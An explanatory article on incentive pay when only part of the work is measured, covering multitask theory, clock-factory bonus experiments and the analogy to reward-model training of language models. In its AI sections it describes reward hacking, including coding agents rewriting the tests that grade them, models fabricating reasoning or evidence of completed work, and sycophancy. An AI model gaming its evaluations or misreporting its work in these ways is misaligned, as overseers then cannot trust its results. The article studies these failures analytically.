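# How incentives tied to measured output distort effort when only part of the work is measured, in workers and in trained AI models

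## Pay for measured output and training on scored output

Many employers pay workers partly for results they can count, but most jobs also include other work. A worker who earns more by producing more of what the employer counts may put less effort into the rest, a risk economists and management scholars have written about since at least the 1970s. Developers of language models now face a similar problem when they train a model to raise a numerical score that covers only some of what they want from an answer.

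Suppose a worker's pay depends on how many wall clocks she assembles. An inspector checks a few clocks for defects, but nobody records who made which clock, so a loose hand or a crooked label doesn't reduce her pay. The number of clocks is the *measured work*, the part of the job that enters the formula for her pay. The care she takes over each clock is *unmeasured work*. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar arrangement at five clock and electronics manufacturers in Fujian, on China's south-eastern coast. Managers recorded how much each worker produced in jobs such as packaging and wedging parts into clock modules, but they sampled at most 5% of the goods for defects and didn't record who had made the sampled items.

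### Five ways to pay her

Suppose she finishes 50 clocks in a normal hour and could finish 60 if she hurried. A *fixed wage* pays the same for the hour however many clocks she finishes. A *piece rate* pays a set amount for each clock. A *bonus above a target* pays extra only for clocks beyond a set number. A *tournament* awards prizes by rank, so her pay depends on whether she beats a co-worker but not on how many more clocks she finishes. *Linear relative pay* starts with a base sum, then adds a fixed amount for each clock she finishes above the group's average or subtracts the same amount for each clock below it. The table uses made-up amounts in yuan.

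| Scheme | Pay for the hour | At 50 clocks | At 60 clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 8 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Piece rate | 0.16 × clocks | 0.16 × 50 = 8.00 | 0.16 × 60 = 9.60 |
| Bonus above a target of 55 | 8 + 0.40 × clocks beyond 55 | 8 + 0 = 8.00 | 8 + 0.40 × 5 = 10.00 |
| Tournament against a co-worker who makes 55 | 10 for the higher count, 6 for the lower | 6.00 | 10.00 |
| Linear relative pay, group average 50 | 8 + 0.16 × (clocks − average) | 8 + 0.16 × 0 = 8.00 | 8 + 0.16 × 10 = 9.60 |

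Hong and colleagues write the bonus as α₁(x − y), where x is the number of units a worker makes and y is her target, and add it to whatever she already earns. A worker who cannot reach the target of 55 clocks has no reason to speed up. A worker already past 55 earns two and a half times as much for each further clock as the piece rate in the table would pay.

Tournaments and linear relative pay are both forms of *relative pay*, since a worker's earnings depend partly on her co-workers' output. In the classic analysis of tournaments, Lazear and Rosen (1981) suggest that an executive's large salary may work as a prize for the people below, who can hope to win the post. In a tournament, a worker who makes 56 clocks against a rival's 55 earns as much as one who makes 90 against 55. Under linear relative pay the size of the gap matters, and Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2004), in *Relative and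 Absolute Incentives*, use this difference to distinguish the two. The British fruit farm they studied used a scheme similar to the linear one. It divided each picker's output by the average in the field and multiplied the result by a fixed hourly sum. With the clock worker's figures, that gives 60/50 × 8 = 9.60.

Under the linear scheme, pay is relative, so a worker who makes more clocks earns more at her colleagues' expense. If one worker in a group of ten makes one more clock and the others make as many as before, the group's average rises by a tenth of a clock. Her pay rises by 0.16 × 0.9 = 0.144 yuan, and each of the nine others loses 0.016 yuan. Their losses add up to 0.144 yuan, so the employer's wage bill stays the same.

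Employers have a reason to accept this. If a bad batch of parts means everybody makes ten fewer clocks, a piece rate cuts everybody's pay, while relative pay stays the same. Bandiera and colleagues learned from interviews that the fruit farm's managers chose relative pay because weather and field conditions affected all pickers together. IZA World of Labor, a series of research summaries, lists the same advantage for tournaments and adds that they may require less information about each worker, because the employer only needs to know who made more to award a prize.

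### How scores train a language model

A language model responds to a prompt by drawing each fragment of text in turn from a probability distribution, so any particular response has some probability. Training changes those probabilities. The model being trained is called the *policy*, a rule that turns a prompt into a response.

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to most prompts, so developers usually begin with comparisons. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one; sometimes another model does the picking. From many such pairs the developers train a *reward model*, typically a language model altered so that its output is a single number. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects the numbers to the choices. If response A has score $r_A$ and response B has score $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

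$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices the judges made. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this determines only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 7 means nothing until someone fixes a zero and a unit.

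For some tasks, an automatic test can replace the reward model. A unit test runs a model's code on inputs with known results, and a checker can compare the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one. These tests cost less than human judgments and are less noisy. However, they require problems with known answers, and Liu and colleagues note that many of them score only the end result. A lucky guess then gets the same score as a sound derivation, and a program can pass even if other programmers can't read it.

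The standard way to use the scores is reinforcement learning. The policy produces responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model or the test scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The changed policy then responds to the next batch. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, for example, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) train small open models this way. Each run takes 600 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt, or about 307,000 scored responses. Their algorithm compares each response's score with the average of the other seven to the same prompt. This resembles relative pay, but no co-workers lose by it because one policy produces all eight responses.

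Developers usually restrain the process with a penalty for moving far from the starting point. The policy then maximizes

$$\text{average score} - \beta \, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})$$

where $\pi$ is the trained policy, $\pi_{\text{init}}$ the policy before training and β the weight of the penalty, 0.005 in the runs of Wang and colleagues. The *KL divergence*, $D_{KL}$, measures how far the distribution of responses has moved. To compute it, take the responses that the trained policy gives, find the logarithm of how many times more probable each has become, and average. If a policy once gave two responses with equal probability and now gives one of them 90% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The case for the penalty is that a reward model learns from text of the kind the starting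 policy produces, and its scores deserve less trust on text unlike that.

*Best-of-n* uses the same scores without any further training. The developer draws n responses from the policy, keeps the one that the reward model scores highest and throws the rest away. The policy stays as it was, yet the responses that survive have a different distribution, and its distance from the original has a simple formula:

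$$D_{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

If all possible responses are ranked by score and u is a response's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, which is concentrated near 1, and the average logarithm of that density is the expression above. It comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4 and about 4.5 for n = 256, so distance grows slowly while the compute needed to draw responses grows in proportion to n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats the formula as exact, which it is only if no two responses tie. Wang and colleagues use it as an upper limit.

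The score that training or selection raises is called the *proxy reward* because it stands in for what people want. Researchers need a separate measure to find out whether a higher proxy reward means better answers, and asking people to judge enough responses is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead use a large reward model to label which response in each pair is better. They train smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies, then use the large model to score the resulting answers. That score is the *gold reward*. Wang and colleagues average the scores of two large reward models and check the result against judges from an unrelated model family. "Gold" here means only that the measure is better than the proxy, so if both make the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it. Experiments on workers can also have a gold measure. Hong and colleagues hired inspectors who secretly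 examined every item and recorded who had made it.

### From Kerr's folly to reward hacking

The management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* in 1975, and a management journal reissued it as a classic twenty years later. Kerr (1995) starts from the observation that most organisms find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, "or at least pretend to do" them, often neglecting everything else. One of his examples is the university, which hopes for good teaching but promotes professors for their publications.

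Boettger and Greer (1994) dispute that this is folly. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, they argue that organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward that looks inconsistent can be a sensible way to do so. If they are right, a gap between what an employer pays for and what it hopes for is not by itself evidence of a mistake. To judge that, one would also have to know what the employer would lose by closing the gap.

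Goodhart's law also dates from 1975 and began as a remark about monetary policy. The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once an authority uses it for control. In a common illustration, a government that wants fewer births restricts the sale of wedding rings, but couples marry without rings and have children anyway. The popular wording, which Gao and colleagues quote, is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

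Kerr's argument needs somebody who responds to a reward, but best-of-n shows that Goodhart's law can hold even when nobody does. Suppose a score is true quality plus an unrelated error, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores two points above average will, on average, be only one point above average in true quality, because selecting for high scores partly selects for lucky errors. In general, as Gao and colleagues show, the share of the gain that is real equals the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. A higher score still means higher quality on average in this case. Some further problem is needed to produce the worst form of *overoptimization* (training against a proxy past the point where true quality stops rising or starts to fall), in which quality falls as the score rises.

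Machine-learning researchers use the broader term *reward hacking* for raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve its purpose. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), the technical report on an open model with 35 billion parameters, counts weakening a grader and fabricating evidence of finished work as reward hacking, but excludes ordinary errors that play no part in influencing the evaluation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), also cites a stricter formal definition that requires true reward to fall. Padding an answer with harmless filler to please a reward model counts as reward hacking only under the broad definition.

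### Moving effort, manipulating the measure, harming competitors

Kerr's phrase about pretending runs together two kinds of behaviour that call for different remedies, and relative pay adds another.

A worker can move effort from unmeasured work to measured work. The clock worker speeds up and stops checking that the hands are tight, though her count of finished clocks is still accurate. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) describe the general case, in which a piece rate raises volume at the expense of quality. They add that where quality is secure, workers may neglect the machines instead. The closest equivalent in a language model is learning to produce longer and more flattering answers because these score well, while training does not reinforce accuracy that the reward model cannot detect. "Effort" applies only loosely here, because a model has no working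 day to divide up and training strengthens whatever raised the score.

Manipulating a measure makes the result false. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students answers to questions on a statewide test of basic skills to improve her own performance rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention the case in a footnote to a passage about a different worry, that teachers paid by test scores would drill basic skills and stop teaching creative thinking, which suggests that the two problems are easily confused. Drilling does raise students' basic skills, whereas the Greenville teacher raised only their scores. A coding agent, meaning a model that can edit files and run programs, does the equivalent when it rewrites the tests that grade its code.

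This distinction is not always clear. Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking by what the model exploits, from surface features of an answer to the tests and logs around it. An intermediate case is a model that reaches the right answer but makes up the reasoning for it. The score for the answer is correct, but anyone who takes it as evidence of sound reasoning will be wrong.

Workers can earn more by harming competitors only when their pay depends on co-workers' results. Under a tournament, the clock worker gains as much by hiding her rival's screwdriver as by working faster. Under linear relative pay, she lowers her colleagues' earnings just by making more clocks, but the employer at least gets the clocks. A piece rate gives her no reason to hide the screwdriver, and an ordinary training run has only one policy, with no rival to sabotage.

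Economists have studied the shift of effort from unmeasured to measured work, which they call the multitask problem, more fully in theory than the other responses. Holmstrom and Milgrom built the standard model, which can also represent manipulated accounts. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) extends this theory to AI systems.

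## The theory of paying for one task among several

The standard economic explanation for weak incentives used to be risk. When pay depends on results, a worker's income depends partly on luck, and her employer has to pay her more to accept that risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought this left too much unexplained, since many employers pay fixed wages even though they have good, objective measures of output and workers who would respond strongly to incentives. They attributed these fixed wages to the multitask problem.

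### One measured task and one unmeasured task

Suppose that on a fixed wage the clock worker puts 10 units of effort into speed, her measured work, and 10 into care, her unmeasured work. She does this without a bonus because, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume, people may take pleasure in work up to a limit and need incentives only to go beyond it. Let x be the change in her effort on speed and y the change in her effort on care. In money terms, moving away from 10 and 10 costs her

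$$C = \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{y^2}{2} + kxy$$

The number k lies between −1 and 1 and describes how the two tasks interact. If k is positive, working faster makes extra care more tiring.

The employer now adds a piece rate of a for each unit of measured work, and one unit of effort on speed produces one unit of output. The worker picks x and y to make ax − C as large as possible. She speeds up until one more unit of speed would cost her a. She also adjusts her care until one more unit of it would cost her nothing, because care earns her nothing:

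$$x + ky = a, \qquad y + kx = 0$$

The equation for care gives y = −kx, and substituting this into the equation for speed gives

$$x = \frac{a}{1-k^2}, \qquad y = \frac{-ka}{1-k^2}$$

With k = 0.5 and a = 3, x is 3/0.75 = 4 and y is −2, so her effort on speed rises from 10 to 14 and her effort on care falls from 10 to 8.

To find the best piece rate, let v₁ be what a unit of speed is worth to the employer and v₂ what a unit of care is worth. The employer can adjust the fixed part of the wage so that the worker ends up no worse off than before. Its gain is then the value of the changes in effort minus what they cost her:

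$$v_1 x + v_2 y - C = \frac{(v_1 - k v_2)\,a - a^2/2}{1-k^2}$$

This is largest when

$$a = v_1 - k v_2$$

Each extra unit of speed is worth v₁ to the employer but reduces care by k units, worth v₂ each, so the best piece rate for speed is v₁ − kv₂. If v₁ = 5, v₂ = 4 and k = 0.5, that rate is 3. The extra speed is then worth 20, the lost care 8 and the worker's added cost 6, so the employer gains 6. If the employer could also measure care, it would pay 5 per unit of speed and 4 per unit of care. The worker would still give 14 units to speed but would give 12 to care instead of 8, and the employer would gain 14.

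If care is worth 10 per unit, the formula gives 5 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, so a fixed wage is best. Paying 3 anyway would add speed worth 20, lose care worth 20 and cost the worker 6 in effort. This result doesn't depend on risk or measurement error, since the count is accurate and the worker doesn't mind uncertainty.

If each unit of care is worth 12, the formula gives a negative payment per clock, so the employer would want to charge her for each one. In practice, she could hold back finished clocks without losing anything. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that when workers can do this, a fixed wage can again be best, even if the measure is perfectly reliable.

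### Noise, and tasks that help each other

Now suppose that counted output equals effort on speed plus a random error with variance σ². The worker dislikes uncertain pay, and r measures how strongly. A piece rate of a gives her pay a variance of a²σ², for which she needs ½ra²σ² in compensation. Subtracting this from the employer's gain changes the best piece rate to

$$a = \frac{v_1 - k v_2}{1 + r\sigma^2(1-k^2)}$$

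With the earlier values (v₁ = 5, v₂ = 4, k = 0.5) and rσ² = 1, the piece rate falls from 3 to 3/1.75, or about 1.7, and the worker gives about 12.3 units to speed and 8.9 to care. More noise lowers the rate toward zero, but in this formula only the unmeasured task can make it zero.

The standard test of the theory's account of risk is whether incentive pay is weaker in more uncertain environments. According to *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002), empirical research has not confirmed this prediction. That is a problem for the formula's denominator, but the numerator, v₁ − kv₂, comes from a separate argument that would hold even without risk.

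The sign of k matters more. If k is negative, the tasks are complements: effort on one makes the other easier. The table is again for a worker who doesn't mind risk, with v₁ = 5 and v₂ = 4.

| k | Effort on speed and care at a piece rate of 3 | Best piece rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 18.3 and 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 14 and 8 | 3 |
| 0 | 13 and 10 | 5 |
| −0.5 | 14 and 12 | 7 |

When k = −0.5, a piece rate for quantity also raises quality, so the employer should pay 7 for a unit of speed that is worth only 5 in itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to schools. If teaching basic skills also makes it easier for a teacher to teach reasoning, rewarding her for test scores in basic skills becomes more attractive.

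Two tasks are complements in this sense only if doing more of one makes the other easier for the worker. If customers want only clocks that are both cheap and reliable, that doesn't make it any easier for a hurried worker to be careful. Theory doesn't determine the sign of k in a given job. The experiment in Fujian's clock and electronics factories was one attempt to find it, by checking whether quality fell when bonuses rewarded quantity.

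### Weak incentives and bans on private business

Holmstrom and Milgrom get their strongest result by assuming that a worker can divide her attention among her tasks however she likes, and that only the total affects how burdensome she finds the work. Any reward for one task then leads her to move all her attention away from a task that earns nothing.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a builder who remodels a house. Commercial construction contracts often penalize late completion, but home remodeling contracts rarely do, even though homeowners suffer badly from delays. Homeowners also care about the builder's courtesy, advice and attention to detail, which they can't measure. If the job is worthless without these, the best contract pays a fixed sum, even when the builder doesn't mind risk. Commercial buyers can pay for punctuality because they can better specify and check quality. Holmstrom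 and Milgrom acknowledge another explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design and each change would cancel the deadline.

They use the same reasoning to explain why pay depends less on results inside firms than in contracts between firms. At the time of their paper, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive on sales or profit. A franchisee owns the long-run value of her restaurant, so she has a strong reason to protect it and needs a strong reward for current sales to keep her from neglecting them. A manager doesn't own that value, and the same reward would lead her to sacrifice it for current sales.

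An employer can also encourage a task by banning activities that compete with it. Suppose a company can ban private business during working hours but can't limit it to a set amount. An hour of company work is worth 5 to the company, and t hours of private business are worth 8t − t² to the worker. She does private business until another hour of it is worth no more to her than an hour's commission. If the commission is 4 an hour, she spends 2 hours on private business, which are worth 12 to her and cost the company 10 in lost work, so a ban would reduce the total value to both. If the commission is 1 an hour, she spends 3.5 hours, which are worth 15.75 to her and cost the company 17.5, so a ban would increase the total.

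So strict rules go with weak incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a reasonable response to work that is hard to measure, and they expect pay to depend more on performance for people who work from home.

Holmstrom and Milgrom draw evidence from the American electronic components industry, where some firms employed their own salespeople and others used independent agents. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers thought it was to measure an individual's sales. This finding fits the theory, but Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two explanations for it, and the evidence doesn't show which one applies. Employment might help because the firm owns customers' goodwill, or because the firm can stop its salespeople from selling other companies' products.

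### Splitting jobs, or sharing them

If measured work crowds out unmeasured work, an employer could give the two to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse how to divide many small tasks between two identical workers. In the best arrangement, the workers share no tasks, and one gets the tasks that are easiest to measure while the other gets the rest. The worker with the measurable tasks has strong incentives and works harder. The other has weaker incentives, but she has no well-paid measured task to switch to.

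Regrouping tasks doesn't help the clock worker much, because whoever assembles a clock decides both how fast and how carefully to do it. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge this problem with speed and attention to detail, and say their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to regroup tasks.

Corts (2007), in *Teams versus individual accountability*, shows that sharing responsibility for tasks can be better than individual accountability. In his example, two salespeople serve two customers, each of whom needs both selling and after-sales care, and the firm observes only the sales to each customer. Suppose a unit of selling effort adds one to recorded sales and a unit of care adds two, although both are worth one to the firm. Effort e on any task costs e²/2, so the ideal is one unit of effort on each of the four tasks.

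If each salesperson looks after one customer, the firm can set only one commission rate for both selling and care. The best rate is 0.6, at which each salesperson gives 0.6 units of effort to selling and 1.2 to care. If instead one salesperson does the selling for both customers and the other does the care, the firm can pay the seller a commission of 1 and the carer 0.5 on sales to both customers. Each task then gets one unit of effort, and total surplus rises from 1.8 to 2.

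The drawback of shared responsibility is that each person's pay depends on two noisy figures instead of one. Corts finds that individual responsibility is better if the workers dislike risk enough. But when one customer's sales are measured very accurately and the other's are very noisy, he finds that it can be best to split the well-measured tasks between the two people, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom would give them all to one.

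Two assumptions account for the disagreement. Holmstrom and Milgrom give each measurable task its own measure, so no incentive problem remains once the unmeasurable tasks are moved to another worker, whereas in Corts's example a single sales figure combines two tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that a worker on a flat salary does useful work, which makes it worthwhile to give her the unmeasurable tasks. In Corts's model she does nothing, and the firm gives up on those tasks under either arrangement.

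Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption about flat salaries is the more realistic one, at least for work that people find interesting. Gibbs (2021), in *Job Design, Learning & Intrinsic Motivation*, also adopts it and points out that people put unpaid effort into hobbies, sports and books. He adds that one reason not to split jobs is that doing one task can teach a worker how to do another. For example, a factory employee who shapes both halves of a moving part learns which edges have to fit. In Gibbs's model, faster learning of this kind tends to bring a poor measure closer to real output. But if a few tasks dominate the job or teach much more than the others, faster learning may instead help the employee manipulate the measure.

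### Measures that reward worthless work

In the cases so far, the employer measures something useful but misses something else. A measure can also reward actions that are worth nothing. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by how distorted they are and how much risk they impose on the worker.

A consultant whose client pays by the page can write substance or filler. A unit of effort on either adds one page, and effort e on either costs her e²/2. Effort on one doesn't make the other more costly, so k is zero. Only substance has value to the client, so the vector of values is f = (1, 0), while the vector of effects on the page count is g = (1, 1).

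If the writer is paid α per page, she puts α units of effort into substance and α into filler. The client gets value α, and the writer's costs add up to α²/2 + α²/2 = α². The surplus, α − α², is largest at α = ½, where it equals ¼. If the client could pay for substance alone, the writer would produce one unit of it at a cost of ½, leaving a surplus of ½, twice the surplus from the best per-page contract.

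Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, use Baker's measure of distortion, which is the angle θ between the two vectors, and give the best rate for any number of actions:

$$\alpha = \frac{f \cdot g}{|g|^2 + r\sigma^2} = \frac{|f|\,|g|\cos\theta}{|g|^2 + r\sigma^2}$$

Without risk, the surplus under this contract is |f|²cos²θ/2, while the ideal surplus is |f|²/2, so the employer gets a fraction cos²θ of the ideal. The consultant's vectors are 45 degrees apart, so the client gets half. The length of g does not affect this fraction. If a change of font doubled the page count, the client could halve the rate per page and get the same work.

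Different kinds of mistake can produce the same angle. Swapping the vectors, so that both actions are valuable but the measure records only one, again gives the employer half the possible surplus. The consultant then wastes no effort on filler, but she also adds no effort to the unmeasured task. She would cut back on that task only if the two tasks competed, as they do for the clock worker.

A fixed wage may not remove the pressure to score well on a bad measure either. Kaarbøe and Olsen mention schools that collect test scores but don't pay teachers by them. A teacher may still drill for the test, because good scores could lead to a later raise or a better class. They also show that a distorted measure can sometimes be useful. If workers already concentrate on some visible aspect of quality to impress future employers, a bonus for quantity alone may restore the balance better than a bonus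 for everything the employer values.

### The theory applied to AI

A reward model that scores longer answers higher is much like the client who pays by the page. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (March 2026), Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang use the multitask model to argue that reward hacking is inevitable whenever the evaluation is incomplete.

The analysis has four main assumptions: quality has N dimensions, the evaluation covers only K of them, training makes the policy respond to what the evaluation rewards, and the policy has a limited budget B of effort, such as computation, to divide among the dimensions. Effort on each dimension improves only that dimension, with diminishing returns.

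Let wᵢ be the value of dimension i to the developer and rᵢ the weight it gets in the reward. Wang and Huang suppose that the policy behaves as if it were maximizing quality with these *effective weights*:

$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

The number λ, between 0 and 1, stands for how far behaviour follows the score rather than what the developer wants. They suggest estimating it by comparing a policy's behaviour with and without evaluation.

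The *distortion index* is the effective weight divided by the true value, Dᵢ = w̃ᵢ/wᵢ. It is 1 − λ for every unmeasured dimension and higher for every measured one. When total effort is fixed, the policy therefore gives unmeasured dimensions less effort than the developer would choose. Many reward models are differentiable, so a developer can calculate how sensitive the score is to each dimension, ask experts or users how much they value that dimension, and compute the index before releasing a system. An employer can seldom do this with a worker. Wang and Huang use the index to explain sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They argue that raters who can't tell a pleasing error from an unwelcome truth will train a reward model that overweights satisfaction.

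But they wrongly claim that a measured dimension gets less effort than the developer would choose whenever its index is below 1. Suppose there are two dimensions worth 1 each, the evaluation covers only one of them, r = 0.8 and λ = 0.5. The effective weights are 0.9 and 0.5, and so are the indices. If quality is the square root of effort, the policy divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights, which gives 76% to the measured dimension and 24% to the other. The developer would prefer an even split, so the measured dimension gets too much effort even though its index is 0.9. Whether a dimension gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other dimensions.

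They also claim that a higher index means more effort, but this claim fails when the dimensions differ in value. A policy may well put more effort into an unmeasured dimension worth 10 than into a measured one worth 1.

#### How far "inevitable" goes

Wang and Huang call their central result the inevitability of distortion, and the proof is sound given their assumptions. They show that a policy whose effective weights are out of proportion to the developer's values won't choose exactly what the developer would. The result sets no lower limit on the loss of value. With two equally valuable dimensions, only one of them measured, r = 1 and square-root production, the loss is about 5% when λ is 0.5 and about 0.03% when λ is 0.05.

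This result depends largely on the fixed budget, which makes every unit of effort on one dimension a unit less for the others. If each dimension had a separate cost instead, as in the consultant's case, raising the reward for measured work would not reduce effort on the rest. Unmeasured dimensions would still get less effort than the developer wanted, because their effective weight is only 1 − λ of their value.

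Their comparison is also with the best possible use of the same budget, so it doesn't directly show whether training made the policy worse. Suppose an untrained policy spends 100 units of effort evenly, and training raises the budget to 300 but divides it 76 to 24. Effort on the unmeasured dimension rises from 50 units to about 71, which is an improvement but still far short of the ideal 150.

The assumption that effort on one dimension improves only that dimension, like the assumption that k is not negative, excludes cases where rewarding one dimension also improves another. For example, careful reasoning might make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so a reward for accuracy could also raise coherence. Wang and Huang accept that such links would weaken the distortion, but argue that some distortion would remain as long as the links are imperfect.

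#### More tools, less coverage

According to one argument about AI agents that use tools, each tool adds at least one dimension of quality (whether the agent uses it properly), and some fraction of the pairs of tools add another (whether one tool's output is suitable input for the other). The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tools, so if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that, the share of dimensions it covers falls towards zero. On the same argument, a single overall score doesn't solve this because it compresses every dimension into one number.

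Wang and Huang's arithmetic about coverage is right, but their conclusion that reward hacking gets worse without limit doesn't follow. It relies on distortion rising steadily as coverage falls, which their earlier result doesn't establish. The table shows an example calculated with their effective weights. The example assumes that every pair of tools adds a dimension, developers can evaluate five dimensions per tool, all dimensions are equally valuable, r = 1, λ = 0.5, and quality is the square root of effort.

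| Tools | Dimensions of quality | Share covered | Value lost compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 91% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 9.9% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The loss rises and then falls. When the evaluation covers almost nothing, nearly all dimensions have the same effective weight relative to their value, so the policy divides its effort among them almost as the developer would. But if the weight on each of the few measured dimensions in the last row is multiplied by 100, so that the total reward matches the total value, the loss is about 80%. Whether adding tools increases the loss therefore depends on how the reward weights change as tools are added, which the assumptions leave open. Counting dimensions also treats a rarely used pair of tools as equal to an essential one.

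Wang and Huang also conjecture that a sufficiently capable policy will spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate, but they acknowledge that their argument for this is only partial. Holmstrom and Milgrom would have the employer weaken incentives when a worker can waste resources on manipulating a measure, to balance that waste against the extra work the incentives produce.

Wang and Huang present no data, so they do not test the distortion index. They propose testing the claim about tools by giving the same model larger and larger sets of tools and checking whether quality declines on dimensions that the evaluation leaves out.

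## Field experiments with piece rates and bonuses

Researchers can test whether two tasks compete for a worker's effort by raising the pay for one and seeing what happens to the other. But workers who know somebody is counting their mistakes may take more care than usual, so Hong and colleagues kept both the inspections and the experiment secret from the workers in the Fujian factories.

### One-day bonuses in five factories

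The experiment ran for nine sessions between April 2009 and July 2012, with 126 workers. Some workers packed wall clocks or attachments for GPS devices, and others wedged parts into clock modules. A session usually lasted three days. Each session began with a baseline round of three to eight hours, during which the factory ran as usual. The managers then sent a randomly chosen half of the workers a letter offering a bonus, and sent the rest a letter that only thanked them. In the next round the two groups switched, so every worker worked under both conditions. Each of these two rounds lasted six to eight hours. The experiment produced 2,272 hourly records.

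In one session, the letter set each worker's bonus at 0.2 yuan for every clock part she wedged beyond 700 in an hour. Her group had averaged 597 in the baseline round. In the letter's example, 720 parts in 57 minutes of work counts as 758 for the full hour and earns a bonus of 11.6 yuan. Across the sessions, the target was on average 24% above the usual pace, and workers had reached it in about 12% of baseline hours. The bonus came to roughly 40% of base pay. In a session where an average worker made 60 to 65 yuan a day, the average bonus was 25 yuan and the highest was 111.

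The inspectors worked in a separate room or after the workers had gone home. One item could contain several mistakes. A worker on alarm devices, for example, plugged a circuit into a plastic shell, stuck on a label, folded the instruction sheet and put everything in a box, and could get any of these steps wrong. The defect rate is the number of mistakes a worker made divided by the number she could have made.

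The bonus raised output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4% compared with the round in which workers got only the letter of thanks. These figures come from the May 2015 working paper. Hong and colleagues give no percentages in the abstract of the 2018 published version, and they state the finding more narrowly there, reporting that workers traded quality for quantity but that the effect was statistically significant only for those on flat base pay.

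Hong and colleagues got the 72.4% figure by analysing the logarithm of the defect rate and reading the result, 0.724, as a percentage. Log differences and percentage changes are close when changes are small, but a log difference of 0.724 would mean that the defect rate had more than doubled. The plain average rose by about a third, from 1.2% in the letter-only round to 1.6% in the bonus round.

Much of the gap probably comes from the hours without any defects, about a quarter of the total. Zero has no logarithm, so Hong and colleagues add 0.0000001 to every defect rate before taking logs. As a result, going from no defects to a rate of 1% counts about 17 times as much as going from 1% to 2%. If the bonus moved just six hours in every hundred from no defects to a 1% rate and changed nothing else, the estimate would be about 0.7. They report that the result holds when they add a different small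 number and when they use the defect rate itself, so the direction of the effect looks fairly secure. A third seems a better guide to its size than 72.4%.

### Why existing pay matters

Three of the five firms paid these workers a flat hourly wage and the other two paid piece rates, with the bonus added on top. Among the 64 workers on flat pay, the bonus raised output by 29.0% and the defect rate by 97.0%, both measured on a logarithmic scale. Among the 62 workers already on piece rates, output rose by only 3.7%, and the defect rate did not rise significantly. The table gives the plain averages.

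| Base pay | Measure | Baseline | Letter only | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | Defect rate | 1.904% | 2.367% | 3.161% |
| Flat wage | Hours in which the worker reached the target | 7.9% | 51.1% | 87.1% |
| Piece rate | Defect rate | 0.132% | 0.123% | 0.125% |
| Piece rate | Hours in which the worker reached the target | 14.6% | 23.2% | 30.5% |

Hong and colleagues' explanation is that people on piece rates were already working near their limit. In the two-task model above, this would make no difference, because the cost of one more unit of effort rises in a straight line, so a given bonus adds the same amount of speed at any starting point. They assume instead that this cost rises more and more steeply. Suppose that when a worker has added x units of speed to the pace she would choose without any incentive, going slightly faster costs her x² per unit. On a flat wage, a bonus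 of 4 per unit raises x from 0 to 2. On a piece rate of 12, x is already about 3.5, and the same bonus raises it only to 4. Since she hardly speeds up, she has little reason to take less care.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Hong and colleagues randomized the bonus but not the base pay, which each factory had chosen for itself, and the work also differed. In all the piece-rate sessions, workers wedged parts or twined metal threads, averaging more than 500 units an hour. In the flat-wage sessions, they packed or finished between 24 and 122 goods an hour. Even before the bonus, the defect rate was 14 times as high on flat pay as on piece rates. The researchers chose simple supporting jobs to make the two groups of workers comparable, and they argue that people were unlikely to have picked their employer for its pay scheme. But mistakes were rare in the piece-rate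 jobs, so those jobs may have left less room for haste to cause defects.

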